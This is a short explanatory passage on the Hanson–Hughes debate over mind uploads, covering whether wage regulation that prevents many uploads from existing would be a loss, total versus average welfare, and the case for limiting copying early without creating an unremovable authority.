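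Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. By the end of their debate, Hanson and Hughes both expected that regulation raising uploads' wages a lot would keep most potential uploads from existing, and both thought it would need global enforcement. They still disagreed about whether it would be a loss if those uploads never existed. Evidence also can't settle whether to judge a population by its total or average welfare, or whether contented workers who never laugh have missed anything.

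People who are unsure which values are right may want to limit copying early to keep their options open, because a government can relax a limit later more easily than it can switch off surplus copies. The same caution is a reason not to create an authority that nobody could remove if the limit turned out to be a mistake.
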